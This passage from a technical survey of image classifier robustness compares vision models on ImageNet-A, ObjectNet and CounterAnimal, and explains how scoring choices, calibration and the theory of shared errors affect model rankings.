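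Of the nine models, PEcore comes first on standard accuracy, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and Franca comes last on all three. The order of the other seven depends on the test. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP tie at 87.9% standard accuracy, but EVA-CLIP is seven points ahead on ImageNet-A. DINOv2 is fourth on ImageNet-A but eighth on ObjectNet. Web-DINO scores ten points lower than DINOv2 on ImageNet-A and three points higher on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 is second on standard accuracy but only sixth on corrupted images.

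### How well the rankings agree

Rank correlation puts a number on this agreement. Replace each score by its rank, giving tied models the average of the places they share, and let d be the difference between a model's ranks on two tests. For n models,

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

and with nine models the denominator is 9 × 80 = 720.

| Network | Standard rank | ImageNet-A rank | ObjectNet rank | d², standard and ImageNet-A | d², standard and ObjectNet | d², ImageNet-A and ObjectNet |
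|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DINOv3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| AIMv2 | 5.5 | 7 | 6 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| EVA-CLIP | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| DINOv2 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| Web-DINO | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Franca | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 17.5 | 23.5 | 28 |

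Standard accuracy has a correlation of 1 − 105/720 = 0.85 with ImageNet-A and 1 − 141/720 = 0.80 with ObjectNet. The correlation between the two hard sets is slightly lower, at 1 − 168/720 = 0.77, so they do not both measure a single quantity that could be called "accuracy on hard images".

Nine models are too few to establish which correlation is higher. If they were a random sample, a correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97, and a correlation of 0.77 with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. They are not a random sample, since AM-RADIO learned partly from DINOv2's outputs. Removing DINOv2 alone raises the correlation between the hard sets to 0.90, while the correlation between standard accuracy and ObjectNet becomes 0.79, which reverses their order.

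Small differences in score can also change the correlation between measures. DINOv2, EVA-CLIP and AM-RADIO are within 0.4 points of one another on ImageNet-A, and their order could easily change with another sample of 7,500 photographs. If DINOv2 and AM-RADIO swapped places, the correlation between standard accuracy and ImageNet-A would rise from 0.85 to 0.95.

Most of the agreement comes from the ends of the table, where the same three models lead on all three tests and the same one comes last. Among the other five, the correlation between ImageNet-A and ObjectNet is −0.4. The table is good evidence that PEcore handles hard photographs better than Franca, but poor evidence for any rule about how the middle five rank.

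### Scores from 2026

Standard accuracy has hardly changed since that comparison. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a record of 89.3% with a linear probe, the same figure PEcore reached in 2025, though the two probes may differ in detail.

In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared networks of 300 to 420 million parameters, including two of their own that learned to imitate several others. Five of the networks can be tested with zero-shot classification as well as with a linear probe.

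| Network | Standard, linear probe | Standard, zero-shot | ImageNet-A, zero-shot | Mean of 22 multimodal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (smaller version) | 87.45 | 83.81 | 85.56 | 66.21 |
| IronViT-Softmax | 87.35 | 83.27 | 81.99 | 66.44 |
| C-RADIOv4 | 87.33 | 81.14 | 80.92 | 65.10 |
| PE-Core-L (smaller PEcore) | 87.17 | 83.56 | 90.24 | 64.30 |
| IronViT-Hybrid | 87.12 | 82.88 | 79.89 | 66.05 |

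The five models' linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet are within 0.33 points of one another, or about 165 of the 50,000 validation images. Their accuracies on ImageNet-A span more than ten points. Part of that spread comes from zero-shot testing, which also depends on how well a model's image vectors match the text vectors. But zero-shot accuracy on the standard ImageNet images spans only 2.7 points, so most of the spread is specific to the hard images in ImageNet-A.

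ImageNet-A still separates good models from one another seven years after its release. It may soon stop separating the best ones, because PE-Core-L's accuracy of 90.2% already equals the rough estimate for people, and some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels.

The last column of the table covers general multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words. These models usually contain an image network whose output feeds a language model. Huang and colleagues connected each image network to the same language model, trained every combination in the same way, and ran 22 tests. PE-Core-L came last, although it was the best of the five on ImageNet-A by almost five points. GenLIP, whose linear-probe accuracy was only 71.3%, beat it with an average of 65.6. Many of the tests require reading text, interpreting diagrams or counting, so the result does not contradict the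 ImageNet-A scores. However, it shows that those scores are a poor basis for choosing the image network of a multimodal model.

### A test built from CLIP's weaknesses

A newer model may do well on ImageNet-A partly because its weaknesses differ from those of ResNet-50, the model used to filter the test's images. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examined this possibility with CounterAnimal, a test set built from the weaknesses of a CLIP model.

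They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones by hand, and labelled the background of the rest with terms such as snow, grass or water. They then tested a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) trained on 400 million captioned web pictures. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the "hard" group. They kept an animal only if the two accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

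Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the filter model, which produced a second set, CounterAnimal-I. The table compares networks of similar design trained on either ImageNet's labels or OpenAI's captioned pictures.

| Network | Training | CounterAnimal easy | CounterAnimal hard | Drop | CounterAnimal-I easy | CounterAnimal-I hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
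| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 80.7 | 53.0 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 64.0 | 40.7 | 23.3 | 60.9 | 42.6 | 18.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 | 78.3 | 55.4 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | 67.0 | 47.1 | 19.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 85.1 | 66.6 | 18.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 73.5 | 56.6 | 17.1 |

In all three pairs, the ImageNet model has the smaller drop when a CLIP model chose the groups, and the CLIP model has the smaller drop when a ResNet-50 chose them. Filtering a test set with one kind of model therefore makes the other kind look more robust. This is the most direct evidence that ImageNet-A exaggerates the advantage of image-text models over ImageNet-trained ones. Filtering can't explain all of that advantage, because CLIP also beats ResNet-50 by a wide margin on ObjectNet, which is unfiltered.

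The choice of measure matters here too. On hard photographs, the ImageNet models are more accurate than the CLIP models in all six comparisons, even on the set built from ResNet-50's weaknesses. The ImageNet models had learned these classes from labelled examples, whereas the CLIP models were given only the class names. Larger CLIP models trained on carefully selected data do much better. The best of them scored 83.7% on CounterAnimal's hard group, higher than every ImageNet model that Wang and colleagues tested.

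Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to backgrounds that are rare in CLIP's training data. To check this, they searched a large collection of captioned web pictures for each animal and counted how often each background appeared in the top 100 results. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. This supports their explanation, although many of the counts are very small.

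Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that many of the hard photographs are harder to classify regardless of background. They used a segmentation program to outline the animal, replaced everything else with grey, and cropped to the outline. If the background had caused the whole drop, accuracy on the two groups should have been about equal. The gap fell only from 15.0 to 8.5 points for a large CLIP model and hardly changed for some other CLIP models.

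Their program produced several outlines per picture, and they chose the one that gave the correct class the highest probability. A working system could not do this because it would not have the correct label. A method that chose without the label left almost the same gap, 8.8 points, so using the label doesn't explain the result. Cropping also enlarges the animal, so even the 6.5-point reduction may not be due entirely to the background.

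All the ImageNet models also scored lower on the hard group in the original CounterAnimal, by 8 to 20 points, even though nobody chose the groups to make those models fail. The background may not be the only cause, because it often goes with the animal's pose, distance and lighting. For example, a vulture photographed against the sky probably has its wings spread, while one in a tree is more likely to be perched behind branches. CounterAnimal shows that the filter model affects how different kinds of model compare, but its raw drops overstate how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

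Wang and colleagues also tested two early general multimodal models, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA 1.5, limiting the answers to the 20 classes that the filter model confused most with each animal. MiniGPT4 scored 48.0% on the easy group and 39.7% on the hard one, while LLaVA scored 40.1% and 30.1%. Both contain an image network from the CLIP family, and a large CLIP model tested alone with 20 answer choices scored 86.4% and 72.1%. The low scores therefore probably come from how these systems turned the image network's output into a class name. Models of that generation are a poor guide to what multimodal models can do in 2026.

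### How scoring choices move the ranks

Two teams can test the same network on the same pictures and publish quite different scores.

ImageNet-A covers 200 classes, but most classifiers can output 1,000. Researchers can either count any answer outside the 200 as an error, or ignore the other 800 scores and take the highest of the 200. The second rule is more lenient because it also counts a picture as correct when only excluded classes outscored the right one. *U-JEPA* (2026) allows 200 answers on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R and all 1,000 on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch. On CounterAnimal, when Wang and colleagues cut the choice from 1,000 classes to 20, AlexNet gained 7.2 points on the hard group, while the best ImageNet model gained 1.2. A shorter list of answers can therefore narrow the gap between weak and strong models.

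Rankings also depend on whether models are tested with a linear probe or by zero-shot classification. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, C-RADIOv4 is third of five on standard accuracy with a probe and last in zero-shot classification, six points lower. DINOv3 has no zero-shot score in that comparison. Zero-shot scores also depend on the phrases that describe the classes. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) gives 68.4% for the zero-shot standard accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14, whereas Taesiri and colleagues measured 75.0%, and different phrases are a likely reason. On CounterAnimal, averaging over 80 phrases instead of using one raised most scores by one to three points. It also cut the filter model's drop from 30.2 to 23.5 points, so the photographs were hard partly because of the wording of the single phrase.

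"Linear probe" can refer to different procedures. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) uses three. Two train on 50 images per class, one using the image network before multimodal training and the other using it afterward. The third trains on ImageNet's full training set, about 1,280 images per class. More training images generally make a probe more accurate, so scores from the three are not interchangeable.

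Higher input resolution tends to help most on hard photographs. Increasing the input from 224 to 336 pixels a side raised the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 by 1.0 point on CounterAnimal's easy group and 2.9 points on its hard group. For a larger CLIP model, an increase from 224 to 384 pixels added 1.7 and 4.5 points. This fits the earlier finding that enlarging small objects removes some errors. Because resolution affects scores, Siméoni and colleagues gave every network the same number of patches. Comparing one model's high-resolution score with another's low-resolution score will overstate the first model's advantage, especially on ImageNet-A.

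Correcting the labels changes how models rank on ordinary images. For ReaL, people reassessed which classes each ImageNet validation image shows, and an answer is correct if it matches any of those classes. The gap between the best and worst of the nine models in the table shrinks from 4.5 points on the original labels to 1.9 on ReaL. DINOv3 trails PEcore by 0.9 points on the original labels but ties with it on ReaL, and Franca overtakes Web-DINO. Some of the differences in standard accuracy therefore reflect how well a model reproduces ImageNet's original labels.

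For these models, accuracy on the cleaner ReaL labels predicts performance on hard photographs no better than accuracy on the original labels. Its rank correlation with ImageNet-A is 0.85, the same as for the original labels, and its rank correlation with ObjectNet is 0.58, compared with 0.80 for the original labels. The four leading models are only 0.2 points apart on ReaL, so their order there is mostly noise.

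Scoring a model on its top five answers instead of its first hides much of a photograph's difficulty. On CounterAnimal, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 drops 15.1 points by top-1 accuracy but 2.9 by top-5, so the correct class was usually still among its five best guesses when a similar animal came first. Top-5 scoring can also change which model ranks higher. On the hard group, ViT-H/14, a larger CLIP model trained on two billion captioned pictures, leads ViT-L/14 by 2.9 points by top-1 accuracy but trails it by 1.5 by top-5.

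### Confidence and the option to abstain

A classifier that makes more errors may still be the safer one if its confidence shows which answers to distrust. *Calibration error* measures whether confidence matches accuracy. The usual version sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

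where group b contains n_b of the n answers. Suppose a network gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and is right on 75% of them, and 400 answers with 60% confidence and is right on 60%. The first gap is 15 points and the second is zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points.

A classifier can have low calibration error even when its confidence is useless for catching mistakes. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has no calibration error, but it reports the same confidence for its wrong answers as for its right ones.

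Researchers let the classifier abstain whenever its confidence is below a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of pictures it classifies, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those. Two networks that are each right on 800 of 1,000 pictures have the same standard accuracy, but their selective risk can differ when each skips the 200 pictures on which it is least confident. If all of the first network's errors are among the 200 it skips, it makes no mistakes on the rest. If the second network's confidence is unrelated to its errors, it is still wrong on about a fifth of the pictures it classifies.

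The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises a network's risk across all confidence thresholds. An inaccurate network has a large area even if its confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, so researchers often subtract the smallest area possible at its accuracy. The remainder, the *excess area*, is zero if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 ways of detecting a classifier's errors under 77 conditions: 75 combinations of corruption and severity, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R. Plain confidence, the highest rescaled class score, was hard to beat. For a ViT-B/16, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% of the time, averaged over the conditions. Confidence did better than many methods that measure how unusual an image's representation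 is. One of these methods, which uses the distance to the nearest training images, scored 49% on this network, no better than chance.

Which network ranks higher can also depend on the measure. ViT-B/16 has a better excess area than ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, at 58.2 against 61.4 (in thousandths, where lower is better). ConvNeXt-B does better, at 96.1 against 98.2, on the share of all pictures that the classifier both answers and gets wrong, averaged over thresholds. Higher accuracy still improves this second score, whereas excess area removes most of accuracy's effect. Someone deploying a classifier would usually care more about the second measure, since it counts the mistakes that get through.

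Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, combines the model's confidence with a check on the vector that represents the image. It first discards the 512 directions in which the vectors of correctly classified training images vary most, because these mainly carry class information that confidence already reflects. It then measures how far the rest of a new image's vector is from those of training images in the predicted class. It converts this distance and the confidence to percentiles and combines them, using a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

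CANARY matched or beat plain confidence on excess area in 382 of 385 comparisons across five networks, but most of the gains were very small. The average for ViT-B/16 rose only 0.1 points from 85%, and the average for EfficientNet-B4, a weaker network, rose from 83.2% to 84.1%. These averages mostly reflect results on corrupted images, which make up 75 of the 77 conditions. The gains were largest on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

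CANARY helps more when a network's confidence is less reliable to begin with. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of training. The version with less reliable confidence on ordinary pictures gained about one point on ObjectNet, and the other gained almost nothing. CANARY can't catch every confident mistake in either version, because a photograph whose representation looks typical of the wrong class passes both checks.

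## Theory: when two test sets should rank models alike

Whether a filtered test set ranks models in the same order as ordinary images depends on which errors each model shares with the filter model. Let f be the filter model and g the model under test. If the filter discards every image that f classifies correctly, g's accuracy on the remaining images is the probability that g is right given that f is wrong:

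P(g right | f wrong) = 1 − P(both wrong) / P(f wrong).

Take 1,000 images, of which f misclassifies 240. The table shows how four invented models would score on those 240.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors shared with f | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the filtered set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 160 | 80 | 33 |
| B | 200 | 190 | 80 | 21 |
| C | 300 | 170 | 70 | 29 |
| D | 200 | 48 | 80 | 80 |

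Models A and B are equally accurate on ordinary images, but A is much more accurate on the filtered set because it shares fewer errors with f. Model C also beats B there, despite making 100 more errors overall. Model D's errors are independent of f's, so the filter doesn't lower its accuracy.

The example filters the same images used to measure standard accuracy, and it leaves out ImageNet-A's separate image sources, 15% confidence rule and manual selection. The formula therefore gives the direction of the effect on ImageNet-A but not its size.

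Resembling ResNet-50 lowers a model's score on ImageNet-A, but resembling people might be associated with a higher score. A single model can resemble both, so a claim that "similar" models are more robust means little unless we know what they are similar to.

### A test with 18 filter models

The most direct test of this prediction comes from language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with each of 18 networks in turn. They trained many simple classifiers on the filter network's representations of random parts of the training data, then discarded the test examples that most of these classifiers got right. They repeated this until few examples qualified for removal, then tested separately trained versions of all 18 networks on the remaining examples.

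On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most networks scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest network, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The networks' ranking also changed from one filter to the next. Some of this change is noise, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few examples can change a network's rank.

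When the filter and the tested network came from the same pretrained model, nearly every network fell several places in the ranking and none rose. The weakest couldn't fall because it was already at the bottom. Noise can't easily explain this pattern. The filter had been trained further on only a small part of the data, so the two networks weren't identical, but they still shared enough errors that filtering put the tested network at a disadvantage.

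Stronger filters also left MNLI examples whose five human labellers agreed less often. As with ImageNet-Hard, a comparison of models on the filtered set therefore depends partly on its most disputed labels.

### Why shared errors can put models on a line

Shared errors may also explain why standard accuracy predicts accuracy on unfiltered sets so well. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) start from *ordered* models, where each model is right on every image that a less accurate one gets right. For example, if three such models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, all three are right on 60% of the images, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%.

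A new test set changes the sizes of these groups. If both 10% groups shrink to 8%, the accuracies still rise in equal steps and the models stay on a line. A change in the share of images that all three models get right, or all three get wrong, moves their accuracies up or down together. But if one 10% group grows to 40% and the other disappears, the accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two.

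A line therefore requires roughly ordered models and a shift that doesn't change some of these groups much more than others. Mania and Sra checked both conditions for 66 ImageNet models, with ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. For every pair of models, the weaker one was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images. For 76% of pairs, this happened on less than 5% of images. The groups defined by any three models were at most 31% smaller or 38% larger on ImageNetV2, give or take less than a percentage point. For three perfectly ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, a shift of that size can move the middle one at most 5.5 points off the line. If the models made independent errors, a shift of the same size could change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which reverses the order of the first two.

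Filtering breaks the second condition by design. It removes every group that f gets right and enlarges the others. If the models were perfectly ordered, every model weaker than f would score zero, and a stronger model g would score

(acc(g) − acc(f)) / (1 − acc(f)),

where acc is standard accuracy. This is the knee in the ImageNet-A results. With a filter model at 90%, each further point of standard accuracy would add ten points on the filtered set, which is close to the slope of at least eight that Taori and colleagues measured above ResNet-50.

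The arithmetic is less accurate below the knee. Suppose a weaker network correctly classifies some images that ResNet-50 gets wrong, and these make up 5% of all ordinary images. ResNet-50 gets about 24% of ordinary images wrong, so the weaker network would score 5/24, or 21%, on a set made of ResNet-50's errors. But weaker networks score about 2% on ImageNet-A. The 15% confidence rule probably accounts for much of the difference.

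### The Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues also derive a line, but without assuming anything about shared errors. In their model, each picture is replaced by a list x of d random numbers, called features, and belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. The features in class y follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on yμ, where μ is a fixed vector, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each feature. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx.

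The answer is correct when y·θᵀx is positive. That quantity is itself normally distributed, with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier's accuracy is therefore

acc(θ) = Φ(θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, is the *probit transform*. It turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Like the logit, it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

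In the shifted data, the class centre becomes μ′ = αμ + βΔ and the noise becomes σ′ = γσ. Here α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers and Δ is a random direction of length 1. Putting these into the accuracy formula and applying the probit transform gives

Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ),

where cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction. The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second is a deviation from it, and it is usually tiny when there are many features, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles. Its typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

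In their simulation, Miller and colleagues used 100,000 features, with α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. A classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, or 81.5% accuracy under the shift. The random term typically changes this accuracy by little more than a percentage point. With only 100 features and the same settings, the random term would typically be about 1.6 on the probit scale, large enough to completely obscure the linear relationship.

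The derivation depends on the noise being equally strong in every feature. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how strong it is in each direction, and let the shift simply add independent noise of variance s² to every feature. The probit of accuracy is θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ) before the shift and θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²) after it. The squared ratio of the two is

1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ),

which is the same for every classifier only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Otherwise, a classifier that relies on unusually quiet features loses the most, because the added noise is large compared with what was there before.

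A second simulation had 490 features with noise variance 1/2 and ten with variance 1/200, and the shift added noise of variance 1/8 to all 500. With these settings, the accuracy of the best classifier that used only the ten low-noise features would typically fall from 97.7% to 65%. The best one that used only the other 490 would fall from 92% to 89%, so the shift would reverse their ranking. This is the reasoning behind the CIFAR-10 experiment in which noise that matched the images' covariance restored most of the linear trend.

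The linear relationship also breaks down if somebody chooses Δ after seeing the classifiers. Miller and colleagues broke it by moving the class centre directly against one classifier's weights, using a Δ of length 0.03. For a classifier at 90% accuracy, that would cut the expected shifted accuracy from 81.5% to about 66%. By the same formula, other classifiers lose accuracy in proportion to the cosine between their weights and the target's, so a shift aimed at one model also hurts models that resemble it, as filtration does.

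Extra training data can move a model above the line if the data contains information about the shift. When Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from a third, related distribution, accuracy rose on the shifted test set and fell on the ordinary one. Web images may have a similar effect on CLIP, but the theory doesn't establish whether they do.

The model's data are random numbers in two classes, which are very different from photographs in 1,000 classes, and Miller and colleagues don't present the model as a description of real images. The proof covers only linear classifiers, although nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line in the simulation. Under the formula, the line must also pass through the point where both accuracies are 50%, but lines fitted to real test sets need not pass through that point.

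### Label noise and irrelevant features

In the Gaussian model, a random shift does not tend to work against what a classifier has learned. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, study a shift that does work against it, and show how this can make more accurate models do worse on shifted data.

They divide the features into signal features, which determine the correct class, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features, so a linear classifier that ignored them would be unaffected. Their lower bound on the damage applies to a classifier that meets three conditions:

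- It gives every nuisance feature it uses a weight that is neither negligible nor huge. Let the sizes of these weights lie between m and M.
- The shift tends to push against those weights. Let a be the average push, weighted by the size of the weights.
- It classifies images by small enough margins for the combined push to overturn its answers. Let c be its largest score on any image that it assigns to the positive class.

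If the classifier uses n nuisance features, and the random part of the shift is independent across features with a spread of at most s, then the shift reverses its answer on any such image with probability at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n(ma − c/n)² / (2s²M²).

Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, a and s are both 1, and c is 2. With 20 nuisance features, the bound is zero. With 25, the shift reverses at least 39% of the answers, and with 40, at least 99%. A few extra nuisance features with small weights can therefore ruin a classifier that works well on ordinary data.

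Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, can lead a classifier to use such features. The signal features of a mislabelled picture point to the correct class, so the classifier can fit the wrong label only by using irrelevant features. A larger training set with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% label noise, more training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, whereas both rose without label noise.

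Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern in satellite images. They built a training set in which the type of site was correlated with its region, corrupted each label with 50% probability, and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted images. The two accuracies were still positively correlated among networks that did not fit every label, but less strongly than with clean labels.

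ImageNet's labels are much cleaner than that. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, cite an estimate that about 6% of the validation labels are wrong, and the surveys of ImageNet models found rising lines. The mechanism could therefore cause exceptions, but it hasn't been shown to be a weakness of ImageNet models. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that misleading associations can also cause exceptions by bending the line into a crescent. In that study, agreement between models followed a separate crescent above the one for accuracy, so predicting accuracy from agreement would give estimates that are too high.

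### Which real models share errors

None of these theories predicts which real networks will make the same mistakes. Mania and Sra base their assumption that models are similar on measurements, and leave open whether the similarity comes from the training data, the design of the networks or something else.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a ResNet-50 with dozens of other models, most with standard accuracies of 74% to 78%. A second ResNet-50 with a different random start shared the most errors with the first. The overlap in errors fell for models that differed in training settings, design, training goal and training data, in that order. Only two models represented a different training goal alone, so that step is the least certain.

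Their most different model was ALIGN, which learned from captioned web pictures. ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of the images correctly and ALIGN 75.5%, but combining their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%. The 6.9-point gain over ResNet-50 must come almost entirely from images that ResNet-50 got wrong and ALIGN got right. ALIGN would therefore score at least about 29% (6.9/23.5) on a set made of ResNet-50's errors. This is consistent with the smaller drops of CLIP models on CounterAnimal-I, which was built from a ResNet-50's weaknesses.

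Some shared errors reflect the images more than the models. Meding and colleagues tested 11 very different networks, including CLIP, a vision transformer and the tiny SqueezeNet, on ImageNet's validation images. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on another 11.5%. In a separate comparison of small networks, error consistency was about 0.7 whether the networks differed in design or only in the randomness of the hardware.

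Removing the images on which the models agreed made error consistency fall sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. Part of this fall was inevitable, because discarding agreements lowers agreement, and with only two models, only disagreements would remain. Still, the result suggests that a mixture of very easy and very hard images can make unrelated models look alike.

For example, suppose all models classify the same 50% of images correctly and the same 10% incorrectly, and each has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the remaining images. Each model then has 70% standard accuracy, and any two have an error consistency of 0.52, although they share no weakness beyond the 10% that all of them get wrong. If we keep only the images that one model misclassifies, 30% of the original set remains, made up of that 10% and half of the images on which the models' answers are random. Any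 other model gets half of the latter right, so its accuracy falls from 70% on the full set to 33% on the filtered set. A large fall on a filtered set is therefore weak evidence that a model resembles the filter model. A larger fall than that of other models with the same standard accuracy would be stronger evidence.

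## Training experiments: what raises accuracy on hard images

A training experiment, unlike a survey of finished models, compares networks that differ in only one way. Researchers have used these experiments to test ways of altering the training images, compare network designs and data sources, and find out why CLIP does so well on unfamiliar images.

### Changes to a ResNet-50

Hendrycks and colleagues started from their freshly trained ResNet-50 and changed one thing at a time. Their results are mainly of historical interest because the best current models score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

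| Change | What it does | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on Places365 | The network first learns to recognise scenes | 1.56 |
| Adversarial training | Training pictures carry perturbations that mislead the network | 1.68 |
| None | | 2.17 |
| Style transfer | Training pictures take on the textures of artworks | 2.30 |
| AugMix | Each picture becomes a blend of several altered copies | 3.8 |
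| Cutout | A random patch of each picture goes blank | 4.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Convolutions work on separate groups of features | 4.8 |
| MoEx | Pictures swap the average and spread of their features | 5.5 |
| ResNet-152 | The network has about three times as many layers | 6.1 |
| Squeeze-and-Excitation | The network reweights its features using a summary of the whole picture | 6.2 |
| Mixup | Two pictures and their labels blend into one | 6.6 |
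| CutMix | A patch of one picture replaces part of another, and the labels mix in proportion | 7.3 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | The network first learns from about 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes | 11.4 |
| Res2Net blocks | Each block combines patterns at several scales | 14.6 |

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better network designs were a more promising way to improve robustness than training on altered images or on ten times as much data. But every change that added at least two points on ImageNet-A is also a common way to raise standard accuracy, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. Taori and colleagues found that, among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional point of standard accuracy on the same 200 classes came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. At that rate, a rise in standard accuracy of about 0.6 points would account for CutMix's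 gain, and about 1.6 points for Res2Net's. These changes may therefore help on ImageNet-A only by making the network a better classifier in general. Taori and colleagues' survey supports this explanation for network design, since new designs rarely did better on shifted images than their standard accuracy predicted.

The vision transformer DeiT-small scored 19.1%, 4.5 points more than the similarly sized Res2Net-50 in the table, but the two models differed in training as well as design. DeiT-small's training recipe included Mixup, which alone had added 4.4 points to ResNet-50's accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Mixup might explain the difference.

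Training on images from ImageNet-A did not help. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 further on 80% of the dataset, about 30 pictures per class, and tested it on the other 20%. It got less than 2% of those right, and the correct class was among its top five answers for less than 5%. The small number of pictures per class may be one reason, although ResNet-152 gained ten points on ObjectNet from only eight per class. Another possible reason is that ImageNet-A's builders deliberately collected many different kinds of error, so correcting one does little to correct the others.

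A network trained on Places365 scenes and then on ImageNet did no better than one trained only on ImageNet. Training on scenes might have led to different mistakes, because earlier research had found that scene networks develop more internal detectors for objects and fewer for textures than ImageNet networks do.

### Using less of ImageNet

Training on less data did not change networks' effective robustness in experiments by Taori and colleagues. They trained networks on random samples of ImageNet's training set, from half of it down to a thirty-second, or about 40 pictures per class. Accuracy fell on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the networks stayed on the usual line relating the two accuracies.

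They also reduced the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125, and tested every network on the 125 classes that all of them had learned. Again, the networks' results shifted but stayed on the line.

Both experiments reduce the number of pictures in ImageNet but keep the same kinds of pictures. They show that the number of such pictures makes little difference to effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at least up to ImageNet's full size. Taori and colleagues say that extra data might start to help only once a dataset is so large that ordinary accuracy stops improving, but no sample of ImageNet is large enough to test this.

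### Captions or pictures

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways. It learned from 400 million pictures instead of 1.2 million, the pictures came from different sources, and they had captions instead of class labels. Its training goal was also different, and users classify pictures by writing phrases. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences. They ruled out the number of pictures based on Taori and colleagues' result, and tested the other differences.

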